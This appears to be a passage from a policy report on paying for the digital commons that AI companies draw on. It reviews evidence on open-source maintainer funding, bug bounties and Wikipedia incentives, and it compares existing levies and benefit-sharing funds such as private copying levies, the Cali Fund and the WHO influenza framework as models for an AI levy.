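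Money is a poor substitute for what Stack Overflow has lost. When a programmer asks a chatbot a question instead of posting it there, the answer stays in a private conversation where no one else can find it, and a fund can't make it public. AI companies would come closer to replacing the loss by sharing records of how people use their products, as Huang and Siddarth propose, if the companies could remove personal information.

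Hosting costs are the easiest to bill, since a steward could divide them according to each company's share of the expensive requests. But some operators disguise their crawlers as human readers, as Wikimedia found in Brazil. Unless the law makes operators identify their crawlers, only the companies that do so voluntarily will pay.

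## What money does for open-source and volunteer projects

Charging AI companies for the upkeep of the commons helps only if the money improves that upkeep. Most of the evidence comes from open-source software, because companies and governments have paid some of its maintainers for years while others have worked unpaid.

### What open source is worth and what its maintainers earn

The best-known estimate of the value of open source comes from a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School, sponsored by the Linux Foundation. According to The Decoder's *Study*, they calculated that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, and that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every company that uses a package had to write its own version.

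The $4.15 billion is an estimate of what it would cost to pay programmers to write each package again, based on its size. The $8.8 trillion comes from multiplying each package's cost by the number of companies using it and adding up the results. A package that would cost $50,000 to rewrite and that 4,000 companies use therefore adds $50,000 to the $4.15 billion and $200 million to the $8.8 trillion.

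Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects to the $8.8 trillion estimate because, if open source disappeared, software firms would write each package once and sell copies. He is right that companies would never pay anything like $8.8 trillion. *The Value of Open Source Software* works through his case in an appendix and gets only $177 million, but that figure is also hard to take literally, since it is about a twenty-third of the paper's estimate of the cost of writing the code.

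Neither figure measures what upkeep costs. A better starting point is the paper's finding that about 3,000 people, 5 percent of the developers, account for more than 90 percent of the value on both measures. Paying each of them $150,000 a year would cost $450 million, which is much more than any current programme spends but tiny compared with the trillions that advocates usually quote.

Most open-source maintainers earn little or nothing from the work. Tidelift, a company that sold support for open-source packages and shared the income with their maintainers, surveyed maintainers in 2024. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that 60 percent called themselves unpaid hobbyists, the same share as a year earlier. Of all respondents, 44 percent were unpaid and would have welcomed pay, while 16 percent were unpaid and didn't want it. For 24 percent,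 maintenance was part of a salaried job. Only 3 percent had received money from a foundation and 1 percent from a government.

The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source infrastructure, got similar answers from 536 maintainers. Of these, 33 percent were unpaid but would like pay, and about 30 percent earned something but not enough to live on (Swillus, 2024, *What open source maintainers shared with us*). GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* cites this survey for the claim that a third of maintainers are unpaid. That probably understates the share, because the 33 percent excludes unpaid maintainers who are happy to stay unpaid. The agency was asking about a planned fellowship, so people who wanted money were more likely to reply.

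Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22 percent of maintainers in the Tidelift survey had quit maintaining a project and another 36 percent had considered it. Of those, 38 percent cited too little money. More cited competing demands in the rest of their lives, though a salary would presumably ease some of those too.

### Heartbleed and XZ Utils

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a library that much of the web uses to encrypt traffic. It let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of hundreds of thousands of servers. The bug had been in released versions for two years when researchers disclosed it in April 2014. At the time, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

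Within weeks the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each promised it $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and helped fund an audit of the code. The sums were trivial for the companies, which suggests they hadn't known how few people maintained OpenSSL, or had each assumed somebody else was paying.

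XZ Utils, which compresses files on most Linux systems, had a different weakness. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, then complained that Collin was too slow. He replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Over the next two years he gradually gave Tan more control, and in early 2024 Tan released versions containing a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. Most systems had not yet installed those versions.

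Kim (2026), in *Open Source Funding in 2026*, blames both incidents on the gap between how many people use open source and how few maintain it. This explanation fits Heartbleed better than the xz attack. A salary would have given Collin more time and made the pressure easier to resist, but he still wouldn't have known who Jia Tan was. He needed a trusted colleague as much as money, and 31 percent of the maintainers who answered the German survey work alone. The attack has also made such colleagues harder to find. Two-thirds of the maintainers in the Tidelift survey said they now trust code from outsiders less.

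### What funding programmes have achieved

The main programmes differ a lot in who decides where the money goes.

| Programme | Who pays | Amount | Who chooses recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Tech Fund | German government | Over €24.6 million to more than 60 projects | Agency staff, mainly from applications |
| Alpha-Omega | Technology companies, initially Microsoft and Google | $5 million at its launch in 2022, with more since | Programme staff, who look for critical projects |
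| Open Source Pledge | Companies that join | At least $2,000 a year per developer employed | Each company |
| GitHub Sponsors | Individuals and companies | Over $100 million since 2019 | Each sponsor |

The agency's Sovereign Tech Fund pays for defined pieces of work, such as fixing security problems or rewriting old components. Its recipients include the Python Software Foundation, FreeBSD and the OpenStreetMap Foundation (Nestor, 2026, *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development*). It pays an average of about €400,000 per project. Governments can clearly find useful work to fund at this scale, but that doesn't establish how much of it would have happened without the money.

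The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Investing in the infrastructure of the 21st century* mentions an evaluation of the agency's first group of fellows, who are maintainers it pays for a year, and a toolkit for measuring the effects of public funding. No published evaluation appears to compare funded projects with similar ones that got nothing. The agency picks projects that are important and neglected, so comparing them with all other projects would be misleading. It could instead compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it.

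Alpha-Omega mostly pays for security work, including staff at foundations, such as a security specialist at the Python Software Foundation. The software company Sentry started the Open Source Pledge in 2024. Each member pays maintainers it selects at least $2,000 a year per developer it employs, and publishes what it paid. Joining is voluntary, so the pledge mainly reaches companies that already care about paying maintainers. Neither scheme seems to have an evaluation with a comparison group.

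GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, lets users pay developers directly through GitHub Sponsors. Payments have passed $100 million, according to IT Brief UK, or roughly $15 million a year. The money tends to go to people who are already prominent. *GitHub Sponsors* (2022), an early study of the programme, found that developers with sponsors were more active than those who sought sponsors without success, and that many sponsors were active developers. Such donors can easily miss the maintainer of an obscure library that thousands of other programs depend on.

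Advocates want the EU to copy the German model. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter v5* (2026) asks for at least €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year. GitHub helped pay for the feasibility study behind the proposal. The Commission has since published an open-source strategy with a budget of €2 billion over seven years. In *Europe turns to Open Source for independence*, Dries Buytaert, who created the publishing software Drupal, calls the money a start and points out that the strategy is not a law.

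The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) includes a planned Open Source Maintenance Instrument. One indicator in the document's annex is the share of critical software components that the instrument supports. This will track where the money goes, but the Commission would also need to know whether those components became safer.

### Does payment drive out volunteers?

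Payment can weaken the motives that led people to work for free, an effect economists call crowding out. In an experiment published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent pairs of Israeli school pupils door to door to collect for charity. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels, compared with 154 for pairs promised 1 percent of what they raised and 219 for pairs promised 10 percent.

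If volunteers on open projects react similarly, paying each Wikipedia editor a few cents, as a collective licence might, could do more harm than good. The comparison is imperfect because the pupils knew about the payment in advance and it depended on how much they collected. A retrospective payment for an old article might feel more like a gift.

In *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026) looked across 41 studies of open-source and similar projects for signs that money crowds out enjoyment, and found none. Their main analysis combines 178 correlations from 29 groups of contributors, 9,632 people in all. They reasoned that if money displaced enjoyment, enjoyment would be more weakly linked to effort where some contributors earn money, and people who earn or want money would report enjoying the work less. They also expected the link between money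 and effort to vary more from study to study than the link between enjoyment and effort.

This evidence is reassuring but not conclusive. A correlation can't separate the effect of pay from the kind of person who seeks it, and a survey of current contributors misses anyone who left because others started earning money. The analysis also treats developers' actual salaries and their wish for money as the same, although a robustness check compares the two.

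Evidence on how the same people's work changes after they are paid is more mixed. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared changes in developers' activity around the launch of GitHub Sponsors. Developers who signed up to receive sponsorship increased their output, even though signing up alone brought no money. Those who then got a sponsor created fewer new projects for a long time afterwards, however much they received. They also did less community work but wrote about as much code as before.

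NBER's *Open-Source Software Creators*, which summarises that research for general readers, concludes that financial rewards may discourage these developers. That is too strong, because the programme appears to have increased the number of new projects overall. Starting fewer projects also isn't necessarily bad, since a company that sponsors a library's maintainer probably wants them to look after that library rather than start a new one. The fall in community work is more worrying, because projects find their next maintainers by helping newcomers.

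Sponsorship also appears to increase maintenance, the less enjoyable part of the work, without affecting most developers' creative work. An earlier analysis, *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021), found that activity increased in the short term after sponsorship and decreased slightly in the long run. So sponsorship seems to redirect effort more than it adds to it. The payments are usually too small to let anyone give up a job, and a few hundred dollars a month can make developers feel obligated without freeing up any of their time.

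### Awards for Wikipedia editors

In an experiment on the German Wikipedia, Jana Gallus chose about 4,000 new editors who had done good work and gave a random group of them a symbolic award that cost nothing. The award increased the share who were still editing the next month by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted for a year. The editors used pseudonyms, so they couldn't have expected the award to help their careers.

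Awards don't work for everyone. In 2012 Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt reported that barnstars, informal medals that Wikipedia editors give one another, raised the output of the most productive 1 percent of editors by 60 percent. When they repeated the experiment with less active editors two years later, the awards did not increase output, and more of these editors left. Gallus's awards may have reassured newcomers who doubted that they belonged, while an established but occasional editor may take an award as a sign that the job is done.

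The Gallus experiment, which gave editors an award from their own community but no money, is among the best causal evidence on keeping volunteers. AI companies could help in a similar way by naming the pages behind an answer, though it's unknown whether editors would respond to a link as they did to the award.

### Paying for each contribution

Bug bounties, which pay people for finding security flaws, are the best-studied form of payment per contribution. In November 2013, Microsoft, Facebook and the security company HackerOne started the Internet Bug Bounty for several open-source projects, including the Python programming language. Only the first person to report a flaw was paid. Python's maintainers reported more bugs than anyone else but did not claim bounties because of the conflict of interest.

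Zhou, Hui and Kwon (2026), in *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers*, compared Python with Java, which had no such bounty, from January 2012 to December 2019. Python's maintainers reported fewer bugs relative to Java's than before the bounty. They also proposed fewer improvements to the language, although the bounty didn't cover them. Outsiders didn't make up the difference, so Python had fewer proposals and fewer code changes to carry them out.

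Zhou and colleagues think the maintainers had fewer ideas because outsiders found the bugs first. Tracking down a bug often teaches someone how that part of the program could work better. The researchers found no evidence that the maintainers had lost interest in Python or were overwhelmed by reports. The bounty did make bugs harder to find, as intended, but a sponsor who looked only at security would have missed the drop in maintainers' ideas. The comparison assumes that Python and Java otherwise followed similar paths, which is harder to be sure of over six years than over six months.

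Paying per contribution has become riskier as AI makes contributions easier to produce. Curl's maintainers ended their bug bounty in January 2026 because people were sending them worthless AI-written reports. The bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 genuine flaws, so it had been good value while reports took some effort to write.

The Tea protocol shows what happens when nobody checks the contributions. Its founders, including the creator of the popular installer Homebrew, planned to reward open-source developers with a cryptocurrency token, using software to score each package by how many others depended on it. In early 2024 people began publishing thousands of empty packages that listed one another as dependencies, hoping to collect tokens that did not yet have a market price. In November 2025 Amazon's security researchers counted more than 150,000 such packages on npm, the main public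 library of JavaScript code. Volunteers and registry staff had to clean up, and the developers Tea meant to help gained very little.

A levy that paid by volume, links or some automatic measure of influence would face the same problem. People could generate text to match whatever formula the fund used, with a language model doing most of the writing.

### What AI companies have paid voluntarily

Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service that gives companies fast, structured access to Wikipedia, is the clearest example of repeated payment. Google became its first publicly known customer in 2022, according to Storyboard18's *Wikimedia signs AI partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft as it turns 25*. Wikimedia Enterprise's accounts show that it earned $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, up from $3.4 million the year before. That was 4 percent of the Wikimedia Foundation's revenue. The service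 had 13 commercial customers, but some were on trial or paid in kind, and not all were AI companies.

After covering its own costs of $4.4 million, Enterprise had $3.9 million left, a little under 2 percent of the Foundation's revenue. The Foundation limits Enterprise to 30 percent of its revenue so that it still depends mainly on small donors. If the Foundation's other income stayed at about $199 million, the cap would let Enterprise's revenue grow to around $85 million, roughly ten times its size that year. Enterprise's income is therefore limited by what companies will pay. The Associated Press reports that the Foundation gave no financial details of its latest deals. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's founder, told the AP he is happy for AI models to train on the site but wants the companies to "chip in and pay for your fair share."

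The service brings the Foundation revenue and also reduces scraping of its public servers. Customers have a reason to renew that donors don't, because they get something for their money. Few other stewards could copy this, since small archives have no sales staff.

Most other support from AI companies comes as gifts or as free use of their products.

| Support | Form | How often | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
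| Wikimedia Enterprise contracts | Cash, some in kind | Repeated | $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, from all customers |
| Anthropic to the Python Software Foundation, January 2026 | Cash | Over two years | $1.5 million |
| Anthropic to the Apache Software Foundation and Linux Foundation security projects, April 2026 | Cash | Single gift | $4 million |
| Anthropic's credits for finding security flaws, April 2026 | Credits | Single commitment | Up to $100 million, much of it for large companies |
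| OpenAI's fund for open-source projects, 2025 | Credits | Single commitment | $1 million |

Cash can matter a lot to its recipients. The Python Software Foundation had an annual budget of about $5 million, so a gift of $750,000 a year is around 15 percent of that. But a foundation that hires two engineers with a two-year gift has to find new money or let them go when the gift runs out.

Credits are worth less than their face value. A company prices them at what customers would pay, which is usually more than they cost it to provide, and a maintainer can't pay rent with them. Both companies have also offered selected maintainers six months of a subscription that sells for $200 a month. That saves $1,200 for a maintainer who would have bought it, but is worth much less to others. Maintainers in the programme also learn to rely on a product they will later have to pay for.

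Credits can still help. A model that finds real security flaws can save a maintainer weeks of work, provided somebody has time to check and fix what it finds, so credits work best alongside cash for staff. Announcements sometimes add the two together, which makes the support look far larger than it is.

### Licences that require payment

Some programmers would rather make payment a condition of the licence. Bruce Perens, who drafted the original Open Source Definition in the 1990s, has proposed such a licence, called Post-Open. Individuals and small companies could use the software for free. A company with more than $5 million in annual revenue would pay 1 percent of its revenue for access to everything under the licence, and an administrator would divide the money among the developers. A company with $1 billion in revenue would owe $10 million a year, however many Post-Open packages it used.

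Post-Open works only if its collection of software is very large. No company will pay $10 million for one date-conversion library when it could write a replacement, and AI agents have made replacements cheaper. Developers have little reason to join until companies are paying. Perens's own definition of open source forbids licences that discriminate against particular users or charge for further distribution, so most Linux distributions wouldn't include Post-Open software, and many companies' lawyers would reject it.

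Existing projects have trouble switching to stricter terms. A project with 500 contributors who kept their copyright may need permission from nearly all of them. Even if it switches, others can continue from the last open version. When the database company Redis restricted its licence in 2024, its former contributors, with support from Amazon and Google, launched a free version called Valkey within days. Redis went back to offering an open licence a year later. The 2024 restrictions targeted cloud companies, not AI developers, but large users could avoid a Post-Open fee the same way.

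Like existing open licences, Post-Open would bind AI developers only where training needs permission. A company that runs Post-Open software in its products would owe money, but one that trained a model on the same code might not.

### Which payments have evidence behind them

The evidence is most consistent for paying people to maintain projects. In the Tidelift survey, 82 percent of maintainers who earned most or all of their income from the work spent more than 20 hours a week on it, while 78 percent of unpaid hobbyists spent ten hours or less. Paid maintainers were also more likely to have a plan for handling security reports (66 percent versus 43 percent) and to have more than one person review changes (53 percent versus 27 percent).

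Tidelift's business was paying maintainers, so it had an interest in these results. Companies also tend to pay people on large, well-run projects, which would have better practices even without the pay. The figures on hours are more convincing, because people with another full-time job can't spend 30 hours a week on a library. Omidmand and Nosratabadi cite research on Apache developers in which pay was associated with more contributions and did not undermine motivation. None of this is an experiment, but the studies agree, and there is little sign that paying maintainers does harm.

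The direct evidence for grants to institutions is weaker, but the argument for them is good. A foundation can hire a second maintainer when the first is exhausted, check who a newcomer is and keep a project going after its founder leaves. XZ Utils lacked this support. A foundation can also pay for work that sponsors would not notice. However, it may spend the money on events or administration while maintainers still work unpaid. A funder can reduce that risk by paying for specific jobs, as Alpha-Omega does.

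The strongest causal evidence is on payment per contribution, and much of it is unfavourable. The Python bounty improved security, but other work suffered, and schemes that paid without careful checking attracted spam. Payment per contribution suits narrow tasks with a clear result, such as finding a serious flaw, where someone competent can judge each claim. It is a poor way to divide levy money among millions of contributors.

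Wikipedia needs a different mix, because volunteers write its articles and its rules require anyone who edits for pay to disclose it. Salaries for writing articles would offend many editors, but salaries for engineers who keep the site running or build tools against vandalism would not, and the Wikimedia Foundation already pays such engineers. A fund with more good applicants than money could choose among them at random and track both those it funded and those it didn't. Within a few years, the comparison would show how much salaries and grants add.

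## How existing levies and benefit-sharing funds have performed

Existing schemes differ widely in how much they collect. Levies on phones and other copying devices raise more than €1 billion a year worldwide. A United Nations fund that asks companies to pay for openly shared genetic data received $7,085 in its first 20 months.

### Private copying levies

Most European countries let people copy music, films and books for their own use. In return, manufacturers and importers of devices that can store the copies pay a levy, which they normally add to the price. CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026), which the international confederation of collecting societies produced with partners, counts 31 European countries with a levy or similar system. It puts the annual cost at €1.14 per person for an elderly couple with few devices and €3.19 per person for a tech-savvy family.

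Private copying levies raised €1.06 billion worldwide in 2024, according to *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying*, a notice from OPI, the Greek copyright office. CISAC (2020) put the 2018 total at €1.046 billion, so receipts rose by about 1 percent in six years, while prices in the euro area rose by about a fifth. Europe collects most of the money. France collected €4.10 a head in 2018 and accounted for roughly 30 percent of European receipts, which implies a European total of around €900 million.

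The figures for France come from Alaoui, Maréchal and colleagues (2022), in *Rapport du Gouvernement au Parlement sur la rémunération pour copie privée*, the most detailed public account of how a levy of this kind works. When they wrote, a new phone with 64 gigabytes of storage carried a levy of €12 to €14 in France, €6.25 in Germany and €4 in Belgium. A French commission calculates its rates with a formula:

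levy = (T × V / C − A) × K

V is the number of lawful copies that surveys find on an average device, T is the value the commission gives each copy, and C is the device's average storage capacity. A is a discount the commission's members negotiate, and K is a correction, since people with twice the storage don't make twice as many copies. If an average phone had 100 gigabytes and held 500 lawful copies worth 5 cents each, the levy before the discount would be 25 cents a gigabyte.

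In practice, negotiation affects levy rates more than the formula does. Alaoui and colleagues found that the commission's assumptions dated from 2012 and produced very high theoretical levies, which members then cut by large amounts unrelated to the calculation. Rightholders hold half the seats, and manufacturers and consumer groups hold a quarter each. Industry members walked out in 2012, calling this balance unfair. When the commission was later renewed, the government found only three consumer associations willing to fill six seats.

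The Commission copie privée's *Compte rendu de la séance du 11 décembre 2025* (2025) records its president explaining that if the members can't agree, nobody can overrule them, not even the government. He also told members that France's highest administrative court had hinted that the rates were becoming obsolete. In Germany, by contrast, the collecting societies set the rate if talks fail, and manufacturers can challenge it in court. In the Netherlands, an expert chosen by the justice ministry decides in that case.

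The levy also charges people who copy nothing. A company that buys phones for its staff can ask for an exemption or a refund, but in 2021 these covered only about 7 percent of the phones and 11 percent of the tablets sold to French businesses. Exempting all of these devices would have cost €45 million a year, about 15 percent of receipts. Refund claims have since grown and now occupy a large part of the staff at Copie France, the society that collects the levy. An EU court ruling in January 2026 may add to them. According to the Commission copie privée (2026), the ruling confirmed that liability depends on how the buyer uses a device, and that a signed declaration of business use can be enough if a national body checks such declarations.

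Receipts from France's private copying levy peaked at €317 million in 2017 and are now about €250 million. The levy began in 1985 with blank cassettes, and smartphones now account for three-quarters of receipts. The French commission kept the levy going by adding each new kind of device, whereas Japan did not extend its levy to phones and its receipts fell sharply, according to CISAC. A levy that covers new devices can still lose revenue when people stream instead of copying. The EU court has treated songs saved for offline listening in a streaming app as access, not private copies, because the rightholder can still block them (Wolters Kluwer's *Streaming Without Copying*). German receipts fell from €307 million to €221 million in a single year after the rates were renegotiated.

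French law reserves a quarter of the levy money for cultural projects and sends the rest to individuals and companies through collecting societies. About 200,000 authors and performers benefit. Half of them received less than €80 in 2020, while the average was €600, because the societies mostly divide the money according to how much each work earns elsewhere. Even so, the levy supplied more than 40 percent of royalties for most of them.

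Societies that separately report the cost of handling the levy usually keep 6 to 15 percent of the money. Some money passes through two or three societies, each of which takes a deduction. For comparison, GEMA spent 14.1 percent of its income from all sources on administration in 2025 (GEMA's *Annual Report 2025 at a glance*).

In France, the quarter of private copying money set aside for culture came to about €75 million a year. Together with money from other sources, it paid for more than 10,000 grants annually for festivals, new work and training. More than 20 countries have laws that direct private copying money to social or cultural purposes. In 2013 the EU court accepted such funds as an indirect way of compensating rightholders, provided that access to them is transparent and non-discriminatory. That ruling is the nearest legal precedent for the share that Open Future wants to reserve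 for stewards.

Cultural funds are much less secure when they rely on money that collecting societies can't distribute. Under French law, some unclaimable royalties from radio play and background music also went to cultural projects, including sums earned by performers from countries that don't pay French performers in return. In 2020 the EU court ruled that those performers were entitled to the money. As a result, four French societies lost about €25 million a year from their cultural budgets, according to the *Rapport de transparence 2025* (2026) of Adami, one of the four. Stewards would run the same risk if their income came from money that authors failed to claim.

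Payments to rightholders can fall when they come from the state budget instead of device makers, as happened in Spain and Finland. Spain replaced its levy with payments from the national budget in 2012, and rightholders' income fell from about €115 million a year to €5 million. The EU court rejected the arrangement in 2016, and Spain brought the levy back the following year. Finland still pays from its budget, and in 2024 its government halved the sum to €5.5 million, according to CISAC.

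### Public lending right

Public lending right pays authors when libraries lend their books. Denmark introduced it in 1946, and about 35 countries now have a version. Governments normally pay, rather than libraries or borrowers. The sums are small. GEMA's *CISAC Global Collections Report 2025* (2025) puts rental and public lending at under 1 percent of the royalties that authors' societies collect worldwide, compared with 3 percent for private copying.

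In Britain, the government provides around £6.6 million a year, somewhat less than in 2010, for a scheme that pays authors when libraries lend their books. The British Library runs the scheme, estimates national loans from a sample of libraries and pays registered authors roughly 12 pence a loan. Each author can receive at most £6,600 a year, which they reach at about 55,000 loans.

The cap on each author's payment moves money towards authors with fewer readers. Suppose a fund of £100 covers three authors whose books are borrowed 800, 150 and 50 times. Without a cap, they receive £80, £15 and £5. With a cap of £50 each, the most-borrowed author receives £50 and the other two share the rest at 25 pence a loan, receiving £37.50 and £12.50. A French levy with a similar cap would pay its median recipient more than €80, although popular performers would object.

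British authors also receive the payment for library loans when they have signed the copyright over to a publisher, because Parliament created the right separately from copyright. Their share therefore doesn't depend on an old contract, as it does in licensing deals. But the scheme relies on libraries' records of what they lend. AI developers don't publish comparable records, and training a model doesn't involve separate loans of each book that could be counted.

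### The Cali Fund

The fund for digital sequence information is the existing scheme most like a levy on AI training. Digital sequence information is genetic data in text form, such as the order of the chemical units in a piece of DNA. Scientists deposit it in public databases, where anyone can use it for free. A drug company might compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries to design one enzyme, and nobody could say how much each sequence contributed.

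Countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity created the Cali Fund in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, and it opened in February 2025. It invites companies in sectors that profit from genetic sequence data to contribute 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue. The sectors include pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, biotechnology, plant and animal breeding and AI. A company with $50 billion in revenue and $10 billion in profit would pay $100 million based on profit or $50 million based on revenue. Half of the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities, who look after much of the world's biodiversity.

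The UN hoped the Cali Fund for biodiversity would raise between $1 billion and $10 billion a year (Sherrington and Healy, *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund*, 2026). By the end of 2025 it had received $1,000, from which the administrators took a $10 fee (*Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025*, 2026). By 20 October 2026, three small companies had paid a total of $7,085, about $7 for every $1 million of the UN's lowest annual figure, and two more had promised $3,571 (The Straits Times: *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, 2026).

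Paying puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't pay, and no country has passed a law to encourage contributions. Companies also worry about paying twice, since a national government could still charge them for the same data even if they have a certificate from the fund. Some want to know more about how recipients will spend the money.

The drug industry's main international association told the UN that the rates were "commercially unrealistic" and that companies should choose how much to give. Sherrington and Healy found that its written submission also asked for a guarantee that contributions would stay voluntary. Drug companies have an obvious interest in paying less, but their complaint about the basis of the charge is reasonable, because a company may earn most of its revenue from medicines that owe little to public sequence data.

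Governments discussed that complaint at their next conference, in Yerevan in October 2026. In its *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the COP17 Presidency asked ministers whether companies should pay on their total revenue or could count only revenue from products that use sequence data. The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the existing rates and ordered a study of charges based on products. It also barred the fund from paying out before 2028 unless it reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received. Countries approved all the major texts on 31 October and meet again in 2028 (Carbon Brief's *COP17*, 2026), so big changes before then look unlikely.

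### The plant treaty's fund

A charge based on products has worked poorly in agriculture. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which took effect in 2004, pools seed samples of 64 crops and forage plants, most of them in public collections. Plant breeders get samples for little or nothing but have to sign a standard contract.

The breeder owes 0.77 percent of sales, but only after selling a variety that contains the material and preventing others from using that variety for research and breeding, usually with a patent. Breeders who leave their varieties open to others are encouraged but not required to pay. The money goes to a fund that supports projects for farmers in developing countries.

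Collections have sent out millions of samples under these contracts, but no user made a substantial payment until 2018, when the Dutch vegetable breeder Nunhems paid about $119,000. Developing a variety can take more than ten years. European breeders usually rely on plant variety rights, which don't trigger the charge because they let competitors breed from a protected variety. Breeders can also work from their own collections, and the treaty relies on them to report what they used. Governments have had to supply most of the fund's money.

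The Crop Trust, a separate body that pays for the upkeep of seed collections, has relied on governments too. Its endowment stood at $302 million in June 2026, according to its *Donors and Funding Status 30 June 2026* (2026). Germany and the United States gave more than half of it. The seed companies DuPont Pioneer, Syngenta, Limagrain and KWS together gave $3.3 million, about 1 percent.

Since 2013 governments have been negotiating a subscription under which breeders would pay a percentage of all their seed sales for access to the whole pool, which would remove the need to trace a sample into a product. The talks at the biodiversity convention are thus considering a shift towards the kind of product-based charges that the plant treaty's members have spent years trying to replace.

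### The WHO's influenza framework

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Makers of flu vaccines, diagnostic tests and antiviral drugs that use the WHO's laboratory network pay half of its estimated running costs, a share the WHO set at $28 million a year. The companies divide that sum mainly according to their sales of flu products.

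About 70 percent of the money that manufacturers pay under the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework strengthens laboratories and disease surveillance, mostly in poorer countries. The WHO holds most of the rest for use in a pandemic, and it caps the cost of running the scheme at about a tenth of the money. Some manufacturers have paid late or not at all, but the WHO has collected most of what it asked for, and the total now exceeds $200 million.

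Manufacturers have a practical reason to pay. Flu viruses change constantly, and the WHO recommends new vaccine strains twice a year, so companies need the network to keep working. The price is also low, since the whole industry's annual bill is less than the $50 million that a single large drug company would owe the Cali Fund.

The framework's weak point is that it covers only physical samples. A manufacturer can now make a vaccine from a published genetic sequence without receiving the virus, and may then avoid the obligations that come with a sample. As with the Cali Fund, suppliers have much less bargaining power when the data is open.

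### Which features go with money collected

| Scheme | Is payment compulsory? | Does access depend on payment? | Basis of the charge | Who gets the money | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private copying levies | Yes | No | Devices sold | Mostly individuals and companies, often with a share for culture | €1.06 billion worldwide in 2024 |
| British lending right | Yes, for the government | No | Estimated loans | Authors | About £6.6 million a year |
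| Influenza framework | Expected of all users of the network | Partly | A fixed total, divided mainly by sales | Laboratories and health agencies | About $28 million a year |
| Plant treaty fund | Only in some cases | Partly, through a contract | Sales of each product that contains a sample | Projects for farmers | Very little from users |
| Cali Fund | No | No | Total revenue or profit | Governments and local communities | $7,085 in 20 months |

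The schemes with real income either compel someone to pay or supply something that companies need repeatedly. The Cali Fund does neither, and the plant treaty's contract is easy to satisfy without paying. A simple basis for the charge helps but isn't enough, since the Cali Fund has one and still raises little. Whether the money goes to people or institutions seems to make little difference to how much a scheme collects. It probably matters more for political support, because authors who receive payments will defend a levy in parliament.

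Five schemes are too few to separate the effects of these features from those of the schemes' other differences. Private copying levies date from the 1960s and have well-organised collecting societies behind them, whereas the Cali Fund is less than two years old. The sums companies would owe also differ greatly, and schemes that failed completely may have left no records to compare.

Changes within one country are better evidence than comparisons between countries, because less else varies. Spain's rightholders lost more than 95 percent of their compensation when the state budget replaced device makers as the source of the money in 2012, although their works and listeners stayed the same. In Germany, receipts fell after new rates took effect, which shows that the rate matters a great deal even in a compulsory scheme.

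### What this means for a levy on AI

A voluntary AI levy would probably raise very little. Mistral's suggested rate of 1 to 1.5 percent is at least ten times the Cali Fund's 0.1 percent, although it would apply only to revenue from AI. Companies have made individual gifts to open-source projects that were much larger than anything the Cali Fund has received, but they chose the recipients and the amounts. If payment cannot be made compulsory, one option, based on the influenza framework, is to tie it to a service that companies need repeatedly, such as fresh bulk copies of Wikipedia.

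The charge should be based on figures that companies already report, such as revenue, and the law should require regular reviews of it. France's levy began with cassettes and came to rely on phones. An AI levy on subscriptions could lose its base just as quickly if companies moved to advertising or to charging for completed tasks. The law should also name someone to set the rate when the parties can't agree, as the Netherlands does.

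Small companies and researchers should be exempt from the start rather than have to claim refunds, because most French businesses entitled to a refund never received one. Exempting them from an AI levy would lose little revenue, since a few dozen developers would owe nearly all of the money. Distributing the money would be the expensive part, particularly if it passed through several collecting societies before reaching individual authors.

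Stewards of the digital commons need a percentage of gross receipts, written into law. France reserves a quarter of its private copying levy for cultural projects, which has provided steady money, while funds that depended on unclaimed royalties lost €25 million a year after one court ruling.

Another option is to copy the WHO's influenza framework by basing a fixed total charge on the cost of maintaining the commons and splitting it among companies according to revenue. Commons theory supports such a charge. Judging by the WHO's receipts, companies will mostly pay it, although it would disappoint anyone who wants a share of AI profits.

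Copyright levies may not be a legal precedent for a levy that funds the digital commons. EU law allows private copying levies because they compensate rightholders for copies they can't forbid, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted putting levy revenue into cultural funds because artists benefit from them indirectly. Paying for Wikipedia's servers doesn't obviously benefit a novelist whose books trained a model. A levy for stewards of the commons would probably need its own legal basis, perhaps as a tax.

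The influenza comparison also has limits, because stewards of the digital commons have less to withhold than the WHO does. Vaccine makers need current flu samples and can't easily gather them from more than 100 countries themselves, whereas AI developers can reuse old copies of Wikipedia or crawl the public site.

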